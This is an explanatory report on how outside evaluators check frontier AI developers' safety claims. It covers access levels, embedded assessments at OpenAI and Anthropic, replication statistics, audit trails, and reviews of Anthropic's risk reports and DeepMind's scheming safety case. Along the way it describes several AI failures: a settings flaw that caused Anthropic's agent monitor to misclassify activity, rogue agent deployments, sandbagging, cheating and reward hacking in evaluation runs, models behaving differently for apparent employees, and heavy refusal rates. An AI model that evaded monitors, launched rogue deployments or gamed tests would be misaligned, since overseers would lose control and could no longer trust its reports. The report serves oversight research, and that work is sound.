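METR had an informal understanding that this review would only look for confidential information, and it says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

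The warning applies to METR's most important finding, that the model was below the Critical threshold, because METR based it partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared privately. If the scores had supported the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it. OpenAI may never have considered doing so, but a reader can't tell from the published result.

METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company,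 and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, concluding that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This is a clear improvement on the GPT-5.6 Sol terms, but two weaknesses remain:

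- Any company could leave without METR saying so, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.
- METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that this was a subjective judgement and that companies removed some interesting supporting details.

METR also openly says it needs to stay on good terms with the companies. One reader commented on METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Dropping claims that are hard to defend is good practice, but the missing comparisons are a bigger loss because someone deciding which company's safeguards to trust would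 want them.

### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, an evaluator can see all the model's internal activity and fine-tune the model. Evaluators may also get information about how the company trained and tested the model, and access to the company's own systems and staff. The table shows which errors each kind of access helps to catch.

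| Access | What the evaluator can do | Errors it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Test what customers get, after release | Weak safeguards: false reassurance |
| Black-box, before release | Test a version without refusals and read its reasoning | Refusals mistaken for inability: false reassurance |
| Grey-box | Read answer probabilities and some internal activity | Rare dangerous answers, unspoken test awareness: false reassurance |
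| White-box | Fine-tune the model and examine all its internals | Poor elicitation and sandbagging: false reassurance |
| Training data and test records | Search for leaked answers and see how the developer got its scores | Contamination: false alarm. Selective reporting: false reassurance |
| Internal systems, logs and staff | Attack the monitoring and compare official policy with practice | Safeguards that don't work as described: false reassurance |

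Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 2,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who samples 500 answers has a 78% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can supply the answer and read the probability the model assigns to it. This works for short answers that the evaluator already knows, but is much less useful for a long hacking task with many possible solutions.

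More access usually reduces false reassurance, and it can also reduce false alarms. For example, an evaluator with more time can rerun a surprising result.

By this scheme, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, with the valuable additions of the model's raw reasoning and a version without guardrails. This was enough to detect cheating, but METR says that finding out whether OpenAI's models were learning to evade the company's monitoring would require deep access to internal systems.

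The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a model whose abilities have jumped or whose release depends on the evaluation. They accept that deeper access carries risks. For example, answer probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who can test the safety classifiers may learn how to get around them. A developer can reduce these risks by letting evaluators run approved analyses through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights.

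### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of an employee doing comparable work. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that METR found a single software setting that, when changed, caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and even white-box access to the model wouldn't have revealed it.

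The idea gained much wider support after the Hugging Face incident. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and proposed using embedded evaluators to verify that it had. He committed Anthropic to hosting them regardless of what other companies did. According to Krywko, the evaluators would get access comparable to the company's own risk teams' and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

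OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if it lasts past the model's release, the finding comes too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model.

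OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they all work full-time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks for METR's pilot at Anthropic.

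Critics say the access falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

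Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, but Apollo can't verify this from the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company considerable control over the kind of evidence that embedding is supposed to provide.

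Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He hopes it will be a first step.

Some critics object to embedding itself. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators could rotate their staff and have colleagues outside the company review the conclusions, though rotation would lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding useful.

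Testing from inside a company could also affect the results. Transluce reported in August that models were somewhat more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effect was small on average, but an embedded evaluator using a company account should check whether a model behaves differently when the user appears to be an ordinary customer.

### Two standards applied to Transluce's pilot

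On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed an open letter about embedding evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions, covering independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. The letter gives the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms.

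AEF-1 defines minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". How much access an evaluator needs therefore depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator testing only whether customers can jailbreak a product may need very little, while one testing the company's internal monitoring needs a lot.

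Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its own six-week pilot at OpenAI, which will examine how well the company's internal alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in enough detail to compare them with the letter's conditions.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms | Met? |
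|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and have editorial control | Takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI supplies the computing and approves the staff | Mostly |
| Companies use several evaluators with different expertise | One of four groups, each with its own focus | Mostly |
| Evaluators can publish findings and speak to the board | The board's safety committee gets the full report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of any non-public information | Partly |
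| Companies can't retaliate | No protection announced | Unclear |
| Access matches that of senior staff | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's | No |

The terms also prevent Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's internal models caused the Hugging Face incident.

Whether Transluce's access satisfies AEF-1 depends on the claim. Transluce can use at least one internal model, read its raw reasoning, and review many transcripts and a selection of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. That is probably enough for a claim about those evaluations, but it isn't enough for a claim about all of OpenAI's alignment testing, since OpenAI decides what Transluce may see beyond the agreed material. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers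 should be able to judge whether the access was sufficient.

The other standard rates how much confidence an audit can provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a baseline for advanced AI generally.
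- AAL-2 adds more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. This is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 takes still less on trust and covers the company's systems and processes more fully. Nobody can yet do this.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

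Transluce's pilot fits AAL-1 better than AAL-2. Its access to non-public information is unusually good, but it covers only one kind of evaluation and depends on material that OpenAI chooses. METR's Frontier Risk Report was closer to AAL-2 because it covered AI use across each company, but it still relied a good deal on what the companies told METR. At either level, a reader has to assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving the evaluator.

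Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers followed the paper's advice. That isn't a reason to reject the levels, but a developer or regulator should also get the views of people who wouldn't benefit.

### Funding and social ties

Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also point to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about an AI catastrophe. Close ties to a company might make an evaluator too lenient, but a prior belief that AI is very dangerous might make it too harsh.

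Outside evaluators can have personal or professional ties to AI developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked for a developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

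METR's funding policy removes the most obvious conflict. The timing of Christiano's appointment also reduces the concern, although it doesn't rule out that someone expected the appointment during the investigation. The community's small size explains why such ties are common, but readers still need to know about them. An evaluator should publish its staff's close personal and financial ties to the company being assessed and keep people with strong ties off the assessment.

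In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots also include cooling-off periods, along with conflict disclosures. But such specialised evaluators may be hard to hire if they can't later work for the companies they know best.

Using several evaluators with different funders and opinions also helps. If a group that thinks AI risks are exaggerated and a group that fears a catastrophe both conclude that a safeguard works, bias is unlikely to explain their agreement.

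### Access that produces no evidence

A company might truthfully announce that four groups of outside evaluators spent months in its offices, even if none of them tested the claim that the release depends on. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning about such announcements. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

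METR's pilot at Anthropic produced evidence because the evaluator attacked a working system and found faults Anthropic hadn't known about. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they spent six days in OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More documents wouldn't have solved that problem. Chiodo similarly says that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

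How material is chosen for review matters as much as how much is reviewed. Suppose a developer has 40 internal alignment evaluations, 8 of which are seriously flawed, and an evaluator has time to review 10. If the evaluator picks 10 at random, there is about an 8% chance of missing all the flawed ones. If the developer picks them, a clean review provides almost no evidence about the other 30.

Good evidence can also have no effect. In its principles for embedded evaluations, Apollo Research warns that these evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want each developer to make a named senior employee accountable for responding to the findings and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. They also want serious unresolved concerns to go to the board. If the evaluation will inform a release decision, the developer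 should agree to these terms and a response deadline before the evaluators start work. Otherwise it can release the model while the findings are still under review.

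## Repeating the tests and reviewing the analysis

An evaluator with full access and no conflict of interest can still make a mistake or get an unlucky set of runs. A second team can check the result by rerunning the same test, running a new test of the same claim, re-scoring the existing transcripts, or reviewing the argument that leads from the scores to the safety claim. People loosely call all four checks replication, but each one finds different errors.

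### What each check can find

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses | What often prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same test | Lucky or unlucky runs, setup mistakes, undisclosed settings | Leaked answers, bad tasks, a weak harness | Private tasks, retired model versions, computing costs |
| Running a new test of the same claim | Leaked answers, unrepresentative tasks, weak elicitation | Dangers that neither test covers | Cost of writing tasks, shortage of experts |
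| Re-scoring existing transcripts | Grading mistakes, cheating, broken tasks | Abilities the model never showed | Secrecy, dangerous content |
| Reviewing the argument | Steps that don't follow, missing routes to harm, vague claims | False or selectively reported data | Redactions, unpublished reasoning |

Rerunning a test can't reveal contamination, because leaked answers raise the second score as much as the first. Evaluators keep their best tasks private to prevent such leaks, but this also stops most outsiders from rerunning the tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding sensitive weapons and hacking datasets. This approach seems right, but it means only a few trusted teams can ever repeat the most important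 tests.

Developers also retire old model versions, sometimes before anyone has tried to repeat a result. Open-weight models are easier to retest because anyone can keep a copy. Of the evaluations listed on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the only ones without company involvement are of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights.

If an expert needs a week to write each hacking task, a new test with 40 tasks takes most of a year. Re-scoring existing runs usually takes much less work, and it can change a result just as much. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon roughly halved after reviewers found cheating in the runs. France's evaluation institute advises teams with limited resources to first ask which results would change a decision. Those results are also the most worth repeating.

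Many outside evaluations combine several of these checks. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests, such as an open-ended research task and a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Its agreement with Anthropic about the risk therefore rests mostly on Anthropic's evidence. If some of the 212 scores were wrong, METR would have had little chance of noticing.

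### When two scores differ

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and an outside team reports that the same model solved 20 of 40. The scores are 30% and 50%, which looks like a serious disagreement. If each team drew its own tasks from the same large pool, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 40) = 10.7 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 20-point difference, from about −1 to +41 points. It includes zero, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are little evidence of agreement because the true difference could also be 40 points. Each team would need about 90 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points.

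The conclusion can change if both teams used the same 40 tasks. Say the model solved 10 tasks only in the outsiders' runs, solved 2 only in the developer's runs, and had the same result in both for the other 28. Comparing the results task by task gives an interval of about +4 to +36 points for the difference, so chance is no longer a good explanation. The outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer shares its result for each task.

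Even then, the developer may have done nothing wrong. Before calling it a failed replication, the teams should compare:

- **The model:** the exact snapshot, whether it had refusal training, and whether a hosting company ran a compressed version.
- **Model settings:** the reasoning effort and the amount of randomness in the outputs.
- **The harness:** prompts, tools, memory and internet access.
- **The budget:** tokens, time and number of attempts per task.
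- **The tasks:** which versions, and whether anyone had fixed faults in them.
- **Scoring:** who or what graded the runs, and whether one success in several attempts was enough.
- **Excluded runs:** how each team treated refusals, crashes and cheating.

The most reliable way to find the cause is to change one thing at a time. If the outsiders switch to the developer's harness and the model then solves only 12 or 13 of the tasks, the harness probably explains the gap. If every setting matches and a large gap remains, then probably either one of the teams made a mistake or the developer reported only its more favorable runs.

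If the outsiders' harness was better and their successes are genuine, 50% is the better estimate of what the model can do. The developer should use that figure in its safety claim, even though its own 30% was an accurate result for a weaker setup. Averaging the two scores to get 40% would make sense only if the setups were equivalent.

### Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own alignment and safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests and published their findings in August.

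Anthropic found that, overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree too readily. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke invented facts.

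Because these tests were new, they could find problems that the original developer hadn't thought to look for, but they couldn't show whether either company's published scores were correct. Each company also knew its own models much better than the other's, so OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. A competitor may be keen to find faults, but it also has a reason to be gentle if it expects the other company to test its models next.

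### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have run joint tests through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and whether the model invented facts when answering questions about a supplied text. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

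The institutes treated the 2025 exercise mainly as a way to learn how to test agents, so it provides little evidence about whether any particular model was safe. It was still useful, because institutes that prompt and score models differently can't check each other's results. The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. AISI says it covers both the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria used to score them.

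### Measuring old models with new tasks

In January 2026, METR expanded its time-horizon suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It also replaced its testing software and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's time horizon rose from about 2.3 hours to 3.6, while some older models' horizons fell. The apparent doubling time since 2023 shortened from about 165 days to 131.

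GPT-5 hadn't changed, so the extra 1.3 hours came from the tasks, the software or chance. A team that changes the tasks and the software at the same time can separate their effects by running the old tasks in the new software.

The new suite soon became too easy as well. Its time-horizon estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A second laboratory could have got 10 hours or 50 without contradicting METR. One of the main contributors to METR's original time-horizon paper has complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder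 to measure.

Outsiders have also checked the tasks themselves. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in HCAST (about 34%), the collection that supplied much of the original suite, have public solutions. METR had acknowledged this, but it was unclear how many of them were among the 97 tasks it used. The writer searched METR's public code repository and confirmed 35 of the 46 task families in the suite. This sort of check takes almost no effort, but it is possible only because METR published so much.

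### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A repeatable score can still be used to support a bad argument. METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since October 2025, when it examined a pilot report on sabotage risk and agreed that the risk was low. If Anthropic changes a report in response, METR may publish separate reviews of the original and updated versions, as it did for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March 2026. Readers can then see which faults Anthropic corrected only after METR noticed them.

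METR's review of the February 2026 report on automated research shows why reviewers should judge a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, based on information that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. This included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. By the autumn, this had become the main point in dispute.

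#### The November review

In November, METR reviewed the corresponding section of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The relevant part of the threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation.

METR had much more evidence than the public report contained. From 12 August to 29 October, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models, so it reanalysed Anthropic's data rather than repeating Anthropic's measurements.

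Some of the strongest evidence that the models had crossed the threshold was in Anthropic's private report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

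METR also used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump with Mythos and no lasting acceleration, though that reading is hard to maintain once the internal models are included.

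There are also good reasons to doubt that the threshold had been crossed:

- **Analysis choices:** The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.
- **The baseline:** Anthropic may have made unusually slow progress before October 2025. If its normal pace was 25% faster than in that period, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.
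- **Other developers:** When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4.
- **The date:** METR's main estimate is for October, but the August report concerned the models of mid-July.
- **The tasks:** The index measures well-specified tasks, many of which are becoming too easy for the models. Progress on open-ended work may be slower.

People can also disagree about how much of the acceleration has to come from AI. As of October, METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old rate. Someone who counts only AI's contribution would say this falls short of a doubling, while someone who counts the total, as long as automation is a plausible part of the cause, would say the pace has almost doubled.

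Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both statements are about the autumn, so they give only limited support to a claim about July.

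Cotra also checks whether a doubling is consistent with what Anthropic's staff say about their own work. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. In her simple model, researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment computing)

With the same amount of computing, labour must then become 4 to 9 times (2² to 3²) as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find, and staff reported a speedup of about 12 in informal polls. This match is not strong evidence, because the first step would give only about 3 to 5 if labour mattered twice as much as computing. The staff figure also came from emoji votes on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

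Overall, the evidence supports METR's word "plausible" better than a firm claim either way. The evidence is also consistent with a low risk of catastrophe, since an early-warning threshold is meant to come before the danger. METR reported that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

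Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can argue about the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on the rest. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other companies speed up.

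#### The October review

METR's October review of the same risk report was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report. In that section, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

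A review like this can find claims that don't follow from the evidence in the report, but not monitoring failures that the report leaves out. For example, if a monitor's reported catch rate for sabotage attempts is 95%, the reviewers can ask whether that rate is high enough and whether the test attempts were realistic, but they can't search the logs for attempts that the monitor missed.

Reading the internal version of a report helps reviewers even without interviews or extra data. METR calculated its figure of 1.97 from the internal version and couldn't have done so from the public one. A developer that can't host reviewers for eleven weeks could at least let them read the unredacted version.

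Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment and included a section on this in the August report. An AI reviewer may be good at spotting gaps and arithmetic errors. But a misaligned model would have a reason to approve a reassuring report about itself, so its approval is weak evidence that the report is right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, can ask for an external review of the report but hasn't done so. Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

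### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can sometimes find serious problems using only public documents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

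DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind's tests of the model support the second premise, so even a perfect rerun of them would not show whether the first is true. Barrett and colleagues therefore spent much of their effort on the first.

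DeepMind required exceptional stealth because, it argued, ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found little evidence for this beyond a short paragraph, and they looked for counterexamples, which included two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

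The Knight Capital example is weaker than it seems, because the loss was below the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues set as their own financial threshold for severe harm. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike cases were also both accidents, whereas DeepMind's premise is about a model that intends harm and has to avoid detection. But the CrowdStrike case does show that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and do enormous damage before anyone reacts. A misaligned model with access to a similar system might need to avoid detection only once to do comparable damage.

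The review also found that the safety case didn't say clearly what it covered. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm or said whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory. The case applied to internal deployment, which could mean use by a few researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether DeepMind had written the case only as research or had used it to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5.

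Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for setting out its argument explicitly and publishing its tests, which gave them more to criticise than a vaguer safety case would have. They recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the whole system, where it will operate and how it might cause harm. They also recommend that reviewers list routes to harm themselves before comparing their list with the developer's, and write counter-arguments in the same structured form as the original case. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence with a formal theory of confirmation. They found that this helped their thinking, but that the resulting numbers weren't directly useful.

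Barrett and colleagues' most basic concern is how long a safety case can remain valid if it relies on a model lacking situational awareness and the skills needed for stealth. Situational awareness and some of these skills make a model more useful, so developers are actively trying to improve them. Barrett and colleagues want the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

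## Keeping records that let others check an evaluation

Any evaluation that supports a safety claim needs an audit trail, a set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct how testers produced a result. A second team needs the transcripts to re-score runs and a list of every run to notice whether any are missing. Without an audit trail, readers have to take the developer's word that the published runs were the only ones.

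Reviewing stored transcripts can change a result substantially. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which a model plays an airline's customer-service agent. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as database errors and official answers that contradicted the airline's policy. The benchmark is usually scored by the share of tasks a model solves in all five attempts. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

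GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but the transcripts also showed that customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy.

### What the record should hold

The record starts with the plan, which covers the claim, the tasks, the number of runs, the score that would change the decision, and the rules for excluding a run. Fixing these before collecting data is called preregistration. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model.

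A plan can still change, since finding a good harness takes trial and error. The team should then add a dated amendment explaining the change and keep the old version. For example, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, time-stamped its plan in a public registry and listed where it later departed from that plan.

The plan should also set aside some tasks for the final test. As a rough guide, the network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings, and reporting results only on another 20–30%. Otherwise, testers may adjust a prompt until it suits those particular tasks, and the score will overstate performance on new ones.

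For each run, the team should record the exact model snapshot, the company hosting it, the version of the harness code, the settings and the budget. The team should number each run when it starts, so that crashed and abandoned runs stay in the records. The transcript should include everything the model saw. Kirgis and colleagues warn that this can be hard to piece together, because the instructions may come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider.

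The grader's instructions, input and decision belong in the record too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in METR's tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

After the test, the team updates the record with every score change, every exclusion, and the names of the people who approved the conclusion. Before Anthropic chose the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.5, a separate team criticised the staff report on the model's capabilities. Keeping that criticism and any reply would let a later reviewer see which doubts the company knew about.

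Anthropic counted the scores of every snapshot of Opus 4.5 in its assessment, because some did better in biology and others in hacking. This is cautious, but it means each result needs to include the snapshot's name.

### Using a record to catch a selective report

Model M is the invented model whose test plan covers 59 simulated networks. Suppose its developer reports that it failed all 59 attempts and needs no extra cyber safeguards. An outside reviewer sees 118 runs in the log and opens one that is missing from the report.

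| Field | Entry for run 41 |
|---|---|
| Plan | Version 1, 3 March: 59 networks, one attempt each, safeguards if the model succeeds even once |
| Purpose | Final test. Changed to "debugging" on 11 March |
| Model | Model M, 1 March snapshot, without refusal training |
| Harness | Code version 7f3a, with command line, browser and memory |
| Budget | Limit: 8 hours and $200. Used: 5.2 hours and $131 |
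| Internet access | None. Software checked this at the start of the run |
| Transcript | Complete, including the model's reasoning and tool calls |
| Score | Success, 10 March. Human reviewer agreed |
| Exclusion | 11 March, by the test lead: "network unrealistic" |
| Approval of conclusion | Head of evaluations, 20 March |

The model succeeded in this run, and the team relabelled it the next day. The reviewer then finds that the team excluded the first 59 runs on 11 March, including four successes, and started again with new networks. The plan contained no rule that allowed this.

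The model succeeded in four of the 118 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on its success rate at about 7.6%, above the 5% threshold. Under the original plan, a single success was enough to require safeguards. The developer might have a good reason to drop network 41, but it would also need a good reason to exclude each of the other three successes, and those reasons would have to come from someone who judged the networks without knowing the results.

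The network recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final test. The label is useful only if the team sets it before the run and the log records any later change to it.

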